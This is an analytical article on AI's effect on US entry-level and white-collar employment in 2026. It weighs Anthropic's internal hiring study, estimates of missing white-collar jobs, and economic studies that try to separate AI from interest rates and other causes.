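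About a third of employers planned to hire more graduates, 55% planned no change and 11% planned to hire fewer, according to NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026). The information sector, which includes software publishers, was among the five industries where planned graduate hiring rose. If employers were already replacing graduates with AI on a large scale, that sector would be one of the most likely to cut graduate hiring.

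The survey is small, however. La Follette School's *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work* (2026) reports that 185 employers responded, including 142 NACE members, a fifth of the eligible members. Companies that have stopped recruiting graduates have little reason to respond, which probably makes the results too optimistic. The results also reflect plans made in February and March, which employers can change.

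The outlook for the class of 2027 is vaguer. The University of Florida's *Breaking Down the Data* (2026), a June summary of NACE's findings for staff who advise students, describes a stable but cautious market for both classes. It says employers are giving more weight to skills and experience and less to grades, which is a disadvantage for graduates who have not yet had a job.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

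Amodei's company, Anthropic, has published the most detailed account of an employer hiring fewer juniors because of AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the company as a possible "leading indicator" for the economy. McCrory, who had found no significant effect on the national labor market in July, is one of the four authors. They used staff records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

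Juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. According to the study's timeline, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), junior job ads fell especially sharply after December 2025. In January, core technical teams began to discuss needing fewer juniors, and by April engineering and research teams were giving junior hiring less priority. The change had already begun when Amodei said in Davos that he could foresee needing fewer junior staff.

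The best evidence that AI was the reason comes from hiring managers. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Most of the managers did not say this, even though they worked at a company where one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything".

The study also measured how much work employees give to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By August, agents directed by employees were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

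Six agent hours do not equal the work of six people, partly because the count may include a good deal of idle time. Token Runner explains that the count assumes a 40-hour week for each employee and leaves out only waits longer than 30 minutes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. An employee can also run several agents at once, which raises the ratio even if nobody has time to read what they produce.

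Output did rise, with engineers making about five times as many commits (saved changes to the company's code) as six months earlier. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. The study warns that more code isn't necessarily better code and that adoption wasn't random. The most productive engineers may have been the first to try agents.

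Existing staff mostly seem to have moved to other work. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. One design team that used to write short texts for the company's website now writes prompts and tests for Claude. But this doesn't help outsiders, according to the study: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

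### More juniors, but a smaller share

Anthropic tripled in size over the year before the study, so a falling junior share does not mean fewer juniors. The company now has more than 3,500 employees. Technical staff went from 61% to 56% of the total, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) says the company puts down partly to the normal growth of its business departments and partly to coding tools that let other staff build their own software. These figures allow a rough estimate, if the earlier shares applied a year before the study:

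| Anthropic's staff | A year earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | about 1,170 | about 3,500 |
| Technical staff | about 710 (61%) | about 1,960 (56%) |
| Junior technical staff | about 150 (21% of technical staff) | about 275 (14% of technical staff) |

On this estimate, the number of junior technical employees at Anthropic grew by more than 80%. The company has a third fewer of them than the roughly 410 it would have had if their share had stayed at 21%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that headcount "dropped from about 21% to 14%", which could easily suggest that Anthropic had cut junior jobs.

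The number of juniors hired each month is harder to work out. Their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, so total technical hiring would have to triple to keep that number steady. It has grown, but if it only doubled, the company now hires a third fewer juniors than before.

Anthropic is a poor proxy for the US economy. It employs about one in every 47,000 American workers, assuming all its staff are in the US. It makes the AI that its staff use and has reorganized its work around it, while only a quarter of US workplaces use AI at all. Because Anthropic is famous and growing fast, it can also attract as many experienced applicants as it wants, so it might have hired fewer beginners even without AI.

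Outside researchers questioned the framing of Anthropic's study and the motives behind it because the company was expected to list on the stock market as early as November, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* article. A study in which Claude takes over junior engineers' work is good advertising for Anthropic. But the study also describes drawbacks that an advertisement would probably leave out, such as employees spending 20% more time in meetings and struggling to keep up with their AI agents.

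A similar fall in the junior share could also do more harm at companies that are growing more slowly. When a company triples in size, its number of juniors rises even if their share falls by a third. The same fall would eliminate 70 of 210 junior jobs at a company that stayed at 1,000 technical employees. Most US employers are much closer to constant size than to tripling, since total employment is barely growing.

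### Are half of entry-level jobs disappearing?

Nobody can check Amodei's forecast against an official count, because the government doesn't record how senior a job is. The household survey puts a first-year accountant and a partner with 30 years' experience in the same occupation, and the payroll survey doesn't cover occupations at all. Neither has a standard definition of white-collar work. Age is an imperfect substitute for seniority, since a 45-year-old can be starting a new career and a 25-year-old can be a manager. The entry-level share of job advertisements measures openings, so it can fall even if people already in junior jobs keep them.

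Recent graduates in jobs that require a degree are one reasonable stand-in for the entry-level white-collar workers in Amodei's forecast. If half of those jobs disappeared and everyone affected took a job that didn't require a degree, the underemployment rate for recent graduates would rise from 42.5% to about 71%, while their unemployment rate stayed at 5.2%. If everyone affected became unemployed instead, the unemployment rate would be about 32%. Both rates remained far below these levels in 2026, so the forecast has hardly begun to come true on this measure.

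Anthropic's figures are a better guide to how fast junior jobs could disappear. The junior share of its technical staff fell by a third in about a year and a half. If the junior share began falling at the same rate now at employers with constant headcount, they would lose half their junior jobs in roughly two and a half years, by mid-2029. That is within Amodei's window, but it would require ordinary employers to use AI as heavily as Anthropic does, and to start almost immediately.

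## White-collar employment and the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In Davos, Amodei expected more jobs in the physical world and fewer in the knowledge work economy. US employment has moved in that direction since 2023. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

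Both figures come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. The report also estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The size of this gap depends on which past trend one projects forward.

### Which jobs the estimate covers

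Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched RAISE US in June 2026 to help states and employers prepare workers for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation are helping to fund the $500 million effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Amodei's company therefore helps fund a group whose research supports part of his warning. This is a good reason to check the estimate, though job counts leave less room for bias than an opinion survey would.

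The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". But according to Irwin and Brown, the researchers caution that AI may not explain all of the 1.5 million missing jobs, and that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

Irwin and Brown do not list the jobs they count as white-collar, but they put actual white-collar employment at about 31.9 million. That total is about right for a count of everyone employed in a few office-based industries. It is far too low to include everyone who works in an office, since about 70 million Americans work in management and professional occupations alone, a group that includes nurses and teachers.

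In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, added up government payroll figures for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. He found about 3 million missing jobs in early 2026, or 8% of the expected total. That implies about 37.5 million expected jobs and 34.5 million actual ones.

His total is 2.6 million higher than the report's, most likely because his finance figures include real estate and rental firms, which employ about 2.5 million people. If so, the two totals otherwise cover the same industries.

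This definition is based on industry, so a security guard at a bank has a white-collar job, while an accountant at a hospital does not. Professional and business services also includes cleaning contractors and temporary employment agencies, which send many of their workers to warehouses and factories. These agencies employed about 3.2 million people in early 2022 and about 2.5 million by 2025. If the report counts them, a substantial part of its 700,000-job decline may be unrelated to office work.

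### Carrying the trend forward

Levanon's method has two steps. He finds the constant percentage growth rate that best fits monthly employment over a chosen period, then extends it from the level of December 2019:

expected jobs = jobs in December 2019 × (1 + annual growth rate)^years since then

The trend gap is the expected number of jobs minus the actual number. Levanon calculates the expected number from growth between 2015 and 2019, which was 1.9% a year. The report uses growth from 2005 to 2019, which gives about 33.4 million expected jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million.

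Levanon's figures make it possible to estimate the growth rate behind the report's path. They imply that his industries had about 33.4 million jobs in December 2019, which happens to equal the report's expected number for 2026. If the report's narrower group made up the same share of his total then as now, it had about 30.9 million. Growing from 30.9 to 33.4 million by the autumn of 2026 takes about 1.15% a year:

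30.9 × 1.0115^6.75 ≈ 33.4 million

Actual growth over those years was just under 0.5% a year. Each tenth of a percentage point added to the assumed rate raises the estimate by about 220,000 missing jobs, and the gap disappears if the assumed rate is below the actual one.

### How much the choice of years matters

The size of the gap varies widely with the period used, even from the same starting level. These figures are approximate and cover the report's group of industries. Only the first row is the report's own estimate.

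| Growth carried forward | Pace | Expected jobs, autumn 2026 | Trend gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2019 | about 1.15% a year | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 2005 to 2019, adjusted for slower labor force growth | about 1.0% a year | 33.0 million | 1.1 million |
| 2005 to April 2023, extended from April 2023 | about 1.25% a year | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |
| 2010 to 2019 | 569,000 jobs a year | 34.7 million | 2.8 million |
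| 2015 to 2019 | 1.9% a year | 35.1 million | 3.2 million |

Starting in 2015 instead of 2005 more than doubles the gap, because the longer period includes the recession of 2007 to 2009. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts growth from 2010 to 2019 at 569,000 jobs a year. That adds up to 5.7 million jobs over ten years, so the December 2019 total of 30.9 million implies about 25.2 million at the end of 2009. The report's path implies about 26 million at the start of 2005. White-collar employment therefore shrank slightly in the first five years of the report's period, and all the growth came in the last ten.

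Levanon defends the steeper trend by arguing that growth from 2015 to 2019 was so steady across several industries that it reflects a structural rate rather than a temporary boom. But unemployment fell from 5.7% to 3.6% over those years, so employers were hiring from the unemployed, and they could not have continued at the same pace for another seven years. A period that includes a recession is a safer guide to the long run. Levanon calls his figure of 3 million an approximation and says even a generous reduction would leave 2 million.

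Moving the end date from December 2019 to April 2023 adds 600,000 missing jobs to the estimate, because the projection then starts from a high point in white-collar employment.

Allowing for slower labor force growth reduces the gap. The labor force grew by about 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2019 and has grown by a little over 0.5% a year since then, though recent growth has been below that average. Lowering the white-collar trend by the difference between the two rates removes about 400,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

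Workforce growth will matter more from now on. The report's trend for white-collar employment rises by about 380,000 jobs a year, or 32,000 a month. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, cites a research note by the Federal Reserve economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, who estimate that the whole economy needs fewer than 10,000 new jobs a month in 2026 to hold unemployment steady. White-collar employers alone would have to add more than three times that many to keep up with the report's trend. Levanon's trend is steeper, at about 59,000 jobs a month, compared with the average of 71,000 a month that all employers have added this year.

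This weakens one of Levanon's arguments. He points out that the gap is widening, and says it should narrow as conditions stabilize if nothing structural is wrong. With so few new workers, the gap could keep widening for years even if AI had no effect.

### The fall since April 2023

White-collar industries lost about 700,000 jobs, a fall of about 2% from 32.6 million to 31.9 million. Unlike the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs, this figure does not depend on a trend. Axios reports a similar decline of 1.9% for an earlier period, between November 2022 and early 2026, while other private employment grew by 4.1%. These industries normally add jobs steadily except in recessions, so losing them for three years while the economy grew is unusual.

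It would be easy to add the 700,000 to the 1.5 million, but the gap already includes the fall. On the report's path as reconstructed above, the expected number in April 2023 was about 32.1 million, so actual employment was half a million higher. Since then the expected number has risen by 1.3 million and the actual number has fallen by 0.7 million:

1.3 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 1.5 million

The whole gap opened in about three and a half years, and before that, employment had risen above this trend. Levanon says that banks, insurers and consultancies "didn't overhire", but that conclusion follows from his steeper trend, which employment only just reached in late 2022. On the slower trend that his own institute later used, there were about half a million extra jobs, and losing those would have been a return to normal.

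Comparing white-collar jobs with all payroll jobs avoids having to choose a growth trend. White-collar jobs made up about 21.0% of the total in April 2023 and 20.1% in the autumn of 2026. Had they grown as fast as payroll employment overall, there would be about 33.4 million of them, 1.5 million more than there were. This shortfall matches the report's figure, and the method already allows for slow growth in the workforce. But the shortfall is only about 400,000 if the comparison starts in December 2019, when the share was about 20.3%, because the share rose after the pandemic and then fell slightly below its earlier level.

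Slow workforce growth alone cannot explain why office industries shrank, because employers in the rest of the economy found workers and added 4.4 million jobs. Amodei's view of robotics and AI implies some of that difference, but hospitals and care homes would have needed more staff even without AI because the population is ageing.

The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." Job counts alone cannot confirm this, because they fall by the same amount whether employers dismiss a worker or don't replace one who leaves. Low layoff figures make the researchers' explanation likely. The decline also averages only about 17,000 jobs a month in a group of more than 30 million, so unreplaced quits and retirements could account for it.

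Many of the people who would have held the missing jobs probably found work in other industries, so 1.5 million missing jobs need not mean 1.5 million more unemployed people. If all of those jobs had gone to people who are now unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points lower.

### Information, finance and business services in 2026

Levanon's breakdown by industry runs to February 2026. The job totals below are rounded, and the last column shows changes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics highlighted in its monthly reports.

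| Industry | Jobs in early 2026 | Below the 2015 to 2019 trend | Changes during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | about 22.5 million | about 2 million | Gain in October |
| Financial activities | about 9 million | 735,000 | Loss in January |
| Information | just under 3 million | 246,000 | Loss in August |

BLS reported job losses in finance and the federal government in January, and highlighted losses in the information sector in August. In October, it listed professional and business services first among the industries that had added jobs, and job openings rose in that sector and in finance. Newsroom America reported little or no change in any major industry in November.

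The October gain matters because professional and business services accounts for two thirds of Levanon's gap. A lasting recovery there would do more to close the gap than anything that happened in the information industry, but one month is too little to establish a recovery.

All three industries were roughly 8% below Levanon's trend. He takes this as evidence against blaming the shortfall on a correction in technology, since the information industry accounts for less than a tenth of the missing jobs. But information is a poor measure of the technology sector, because the government counts companies that design computer systems for clients as part of professional services. These companies employ well over 2 million people, so some of the correction in technology hiring is included in the professional services gap.

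In *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, Levanon finds that these industries have been producing more without hiring more. He thinks AI is a plausible contributor, because much of their work is handling documents, answering customers and writing routine reports, but he says the data cannot isolate its effect. Output per worker can also rise because the mix of workers changes. If a consultancy keeps all its consultants and a temporary agency lets a hundred warehouse workers go, output per employee in professional and business services rises even though nobody has become more productive.

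### Entry-level advertisements and software jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* also looks at job advertisements, which are more directly relevant to Amodei's forecast about junior office work. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

These percentages are relative changes in the share. If 20% of an industry's job advertisements are normally for beginners, a share 8% below average is 18.4%. By comparison, the junior share of new technical hires at Anthropic fell by two thirds.

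Comparing the most recent year with an average that includes it makes the decline look smaller than it was. If the share had fallen steadily from 2021, the first year would have been about as far above the average as the last year was below it, and the total decline would be 6 to 15%. Even that would leave most entry-level openings in place. The broader economy is a useful comparison because a general hiring slump that hit beginners everywhere would have lowered the share there too.

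Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that entry-level positions made up 4.5% of software development advertisements in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 91.3% in personal care and home health. A low or falling share does not by itself show that beginners have fewer openings. If 45 of 1,000 software advertisements are entry-level and employers add 200 that all require experience, the entry-level share drops to 3.75% while the number of openings for beginners stays the same.

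Software job advertisements have been recovering since May 2025, when there were roughly a third fewer than in early 2020. This recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already making programmers unnecessary, particularly as the models have become much better at writing code over the same period. But the great majority of these advertisements ask for experience, so they do little for new computer science graduates.

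Developer employment shows the same split by age as the wider Stanford payroll study found. In the study's November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, though they calculated that figure before changing how they matched job titles.

The software figures fit the early effect on junior staff that Amodei saw in January, but they do not yet show the later effect he predicted for intermediate staff.

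### What losing half of entry-level jobs would do to unemployment

The white-collar total allows a closer estimate of how far unemployment would rise toward 10% if Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs came true. If a quarter of the roughly 32 million white-collar jobs were entry-level, an assumption made purely for illustration, there would be 8 million such jobs, and losing half of them would put 4 million people out of work.

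If all 4 million looked for work and none found any, they would add about 2.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate:

4 ÷ 171 × 100 ≈ 2.3

Unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 6.3%. That would be the most serious deterioration since the pandemic, but the rate would still be well below 10%.

The result depends heavily on how many jobs count as entry-level and white-collar:

| White-collar jobs | Entry-level share | Unemployed if half are lost | National unemployment rate |
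|---|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 4.5%, as in software advertisements | 0.7 million | about 4.4% |
| 32 million | 25% | 4 million | about 6.3% |
| 32 million | 50% | 8 million | about 8.7% |
| 70 million | 25% | 8.75 million | about 9.1% |

The share from software advertisements is almost certainly too low for white-collar work as a whole, because it measures openings in a field that mostly recruits experienced people. The 70 million in the last row is everyone in management and professional occupations. It better represents office workers in hospitals, factories and government, whom the industry count misses, but it also includes nurses, teachers and others whose jobs Amodei was not describing.

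Unemployment does not reach 10% in any of these cases. Reaching it would take job losses equal to almost a third of all jobs in the white-collar industries, including senior ones. If Amodei is right about both entry-level jobs and 10% unemployment, either many experienced workers must also lose their jobs or the losses must spread to other parts of the economy.

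## Separating AI from other causes

Junior hiring and white-collar employment have both weakened since 2022, which fits Amodei's warning, but interest rates, tax rules, immigration and working habits also changed in those years. Economists can't tell from job counts alone which change was responsible, so they try to isolate AI's effect by comparing jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can do little. Their results now give good evidence that AI tools reduce the hiring of junior programmers, but they don't show that AI has noticeably raised national unemployment.

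### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

Most of the studies follow the same steps. Researchers give each occupation or firm an AI exposure score and sort them into a more exposed and a less exposed group. They measure an outcome such as the unemployment rate in both groups before and after AI spread, usually taking ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing line. Then they subtract one group's change from the other's:

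estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of how AI changes the value of schooling and experience, uses a typical pair of groups. Its most exposed quarter includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, and its least exposed quarter includes truck drivers, construction laborers and waiters. With invented unemployment rates, the calculation would look like this:

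| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 points |
| Less exposed | 5.0% | 5.6% | +0.6 points |

Unemployment rose by 1.0 percentage point in jobs exposed to AI and by 0.6 points in the other group. The rise in both groups may be due to a slowing economy, so the estimated effect of AI is only the difference, 0.4 points.

That estimate is correct only if unemployment would have risen equally in both groups without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose higher interest rates alone would have raised unemployment by 0.9 points among the developers, managers and lawyers. AI's true effect would then be 0.1 points, and the estimate would be four times too high. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but the pandemic spoils that check because it hit waiters far harder than lawyers.

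The design also misses any effect that affects both groups equally. If AI made every employer more cautious about hiring, and unemployment rose by an extra half point in each group, the estimate would still be 0.4.

The employment gap between exposed and less exposed jobs also does not measure how many people AI has put out of work, because people move between the two groups. Suppose 100 graduates who would have become junior analysts wait tables instead. Employment falls by 100 in exposed jobs and rises by 100 in less exposed jobs, so the gap widens by 200 although all the graduates are working.

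### Unemployment among exposed workers

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic applied the design to unemployment in March 2026. Their score, observed exposure, is the share of a job made up of tasks that a language model could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. Use that automates a task counts in full, and use that helps a worker do it counts half. Computer programmers score 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero.

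They used the government's household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those with an exposure score of zero. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more among the most exposed workers, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory's July 2026 update found the same with newer data.

The two groups are very different, so it is risky to assume that they would have followed the same trend without AI. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the others.

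Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that an extra rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers would have to be about one percentage point to show up in their comparison. A quarter of today's labor force is about 43 million people, so AI could have put some 400,000 of them out of work, adding a quarter of a point to the national rate, without being detected. A rise as large as the one Amodei warned about would be detectable. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% nationally.

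Other researchers looking at the whole workforce have also found little effect from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several who found no widespread decline in exposed jobs, including Eckhardt and Goldschlag in an August 2025 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the share of workers in each occupation, reasoning that a major restructuring by AI would change it. In October 2025 its researchers found unremarkable changes, according to Massenkoff and McCrory.

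Evidence from state benefit records is more mixed. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) sorts new claims for unemployment benefits by how exposed the person's last job was to AI. It found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. Such claims averaged about 49,800 a month in the latest figures, for October, down 1.3% from the month before.

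But claims from college-educated workers in exposed jobs rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, as did claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Payroll data from Stanford's researchers had suggested that the whole adjustment was happening through hiring, yet in California, at least, some educated workers in exposed jobs have been losing them. The rise in claims was especially strong in technology industries, so the tracker can't show whether AI or the end of the pandemic technology boom caused the job losses.

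The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* offers an explanation for why young workers can do badly while unemployment hardly moves. It traces the fall in young workers' employment mainly to fewer people going straight from outside the labor force into a job, rather than to layoffs or longer searches by the unemployed. People who stay outside the labor force aren't counted as unemployed. The paper links AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and suggests that the effect on the national unemployment rate has therefore been slight so far.

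### Young hires and programmers

Studies of employment rather than unemployment find larger effects. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) used payroll records held at the Census Bureau to compare combinations of industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas. Employment of 22-to-24-year-olds held steady in less exposed industries, but in the most AI-exposed fifth it fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

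The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but mostly because hires were being divided by a smaller number of young employees. At a 12% rate, a firm with 100 young employees hires 12 people, while a firm with 88 hires about 11. Tucker's figures therefore describe a group that was no longer shrinking quickly but had not regained its old size.

Hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Few employers could have reorganized within weeks, so the timing makes it less likely that AI was doing the work. Some employers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have changed at the same time. When Tucker also used older workers in the same industries as a comparison, some of the trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

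*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve Board economists, examines the occupations that AI should affect first. It defines coders as people in jobs where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of all workers. Coder employment grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

Part of the slowdown could have come from the industries that employ coders, so Crane and Soto calculated what would have happened if coders had kept a constant share of each industry's staff. If a bank with 100 programmers cuts the rest of its workforce by 5%, a general cutback would leave 95 programmers. If only 92 remain, something specific to programmers must explain the other three. After this adjustment, coder employment growth was still about 3 percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT, or roughly 500,000 missing jobs after three years.

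Crane and Soto expect that most of those people found other work. If none had, the shortfall would have raised the national unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. Making the group a quarter larger or smaller removes the statistical significance in about half of their tests. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which is a more believable date for an effect of AI than the date of the sudden drop in Tucker's data.

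### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing occupations doesn't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would address this, but adopters tend to be larger and faster-growing to begin with. They may therefore keep hiring more than other firms even if AI reduces the number of workers they need.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) separates the effect of AI from other causes by comparing firms according to when their software contracts came up for review. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform, when GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023. Large firms rarely buy new software outside their regular contract reviews, and these firms' review dates were set before Copilot existed. The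 dates were unrelated to how fast the firms were growing, so the comparison is close to a real experiment.

A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. Most of the reviewed firms would have made the same choice about Copilot anyway, so the effect at firms that adopted it because of the review must be much larger than 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon estimate that those firms hired 29% fewer technical staff, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55.

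Nearly all of the drop in hiring was among beginners in jobs that consist mostly of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. Departures did not rise, and total technical headcount barely changed within the year because a drop of 16 hires a quarter is small for a firm with 8,000 employees.

Two checks support the result. Reviews did not affect technical hiring before Copilot was on sale, or the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals afterwards. A budget freeze that coincided with the reviews would have affected both.

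In the same study, monthly hires at firms that never adopted Copilot fell by a third, from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the wider contraction in these occupations. That leaves at most half attributable to AI, even in the field it has changed most.

That estimate uses data through June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested lines of code and answered questions, so it doesn't capture the effect of the AI agents that spread later. On OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models, agents' work rose from 8.5% of the text processed in September 2025 to 77% a year later.

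*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin et al., 2026) uses that OpenRouter data to test whether agents affect job advertisements. It scores listed US companies' exposure to agents by how their share prices moved in weeks when agent use grew quickly, and compares the scores with 34.8 million job advertisements. In the six months after Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent, Claude Code 2.0, in September 2025, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.7% lower growth in advertisements. The difference was in advertisements for non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones.

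The effect is in the same direction as the one Raymond and Dillon found, but the method is much less direct. Each score rests on 26 weeks of share prices, and a price can fall because investors expect AI to take a company's customers rather than do its employees' work. Across the full sample, the effect was largest in health companies, where most people would not first look for jobs lost to agents. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, since job openings and hiring have been only weakly linked in 2026.

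### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If higher rates caused the weakness in AI-exposed jobs, that weakness should have begun in 2022, affected workers of all ages and eased after the Fed started cutting rates in September 2024.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, calculated the share of workers drawing unemployment benefits in 22 broad occupation groups, from construction, at the low end of AI exposure, to computing, at the high end. Workers in more exposed occupations are normally much less likely to be on benefits than those in less exposed ones. That advantage began shrinking in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. It did not shrink faster after the release.

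When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, the data seemed to show a large effect of AI. Once they allowed interest rates to affect AI-exposed occupations more than others, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. A study that simply compares outcomes before and after November 2022 could therefore seriously overstate AI's effect.

It doesn't show that interest rates were the cause, though. Rates rose and stayed high while AI spread, so national data can't cleanly separate their effects. Starting from early 2022 also makes later increases in unemployment look larger, because unemployment was then unusually low in almost every occupation. And benefit records leave out graduates who have never had a job.

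Interest rates probably explain much of how the decline in young workers' employment began but less of why it has lasted, and they fit the pattern by age poorly. In the Stanford payroll data, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 was still widening in June 2026, almost two years after the first rate cut, and experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, questions the popular belief that AI is rapidly eliminating graduates' first jobs. At their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the Stanford estimate was sensitive to interest rates, and it barely changed.

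### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, when people spent more time and money online. A correction to that hiring should be largest in those companies and stop once employment returns to its earlier trend.

Overall employment in industries that employ many coders fits a general correction well. Crane and Soto compared employment growth across industries before and after the pandemic and found that growth in the coding-heavy ones was exactly what their earlier growth would predict, so AI isn't needed to explain those industries' overall size. Within them, however, coder employment grew more slowly than employment of other staff. A general correction doesn't predict that difference, though companies may have overhired coders in particular.

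A tax change in the same years makes AI's effect harder to isolate. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for software development costs over several years instead of taking it at once, which made programmers more expensive to employ. This should have affected software companies most, but Crane and Soto also found the slowdown in industries with few coders. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the US. Software job advertisements have been recovering since May 2025, close to when the law changed but two months too early for it to have started the recovery.

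Neither overhiring nor taxes can easily explain Raymond and Dillon's result, because firms with early contract reviews faced the same economy and tax code as firms with late ones.

### Immigration and tariffs

Immigrants often work in construction, cleaning, kitchens and other jobs, most of which have low AI exposure. Lower immigration should therefore reduce employment in the less exposed group and narrow the gap with exposed jobs. The gap has widened instead, and employment of young workers in the least exposed occupations has kept growing. Lower immigration helps explain why the country as a whole adds so few jobs, but in these comparisons it is more likely to mask an effect of AI than to create the appearance of one.

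Tariffs also don't explain well why jobs more exposed to AI have fallen behind. The large tariff increases came in 2025, after those jobs had already been falling behind for at least a year. Tariffs also mainly raise costs for manufacturers, retailers and shippers, whose workers are mostly in less exposed jobs. Uncertainty about tariffs may have made employers everywhere slower to hire, which would lower the national job-finding rate but not show up in a comparison between more and less exposed workers.

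### More graduates, fewer government openings

A surplus of graduates should lower starting pay and raise underemployment, while the number of young people in graduate jobs should hold up or grow. Underemployment among recent graduates did rise in 2026, but young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen, and their starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure. Falling employment without falling pay suggests that employers want fewer juniors, though pay often adjusts slowly.

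A stronger version of the argument is that people may be staying in education longer, which would leave fewer of them working at 22 to 24 regardless of employer demand. Tucker lists rising education among workers in exposed occupations as a possible explanation. If that is the cause, the missing workers should start work a few years later, but so far employment in exposed occupations has also lagged somewhat at ages 26 to 30.

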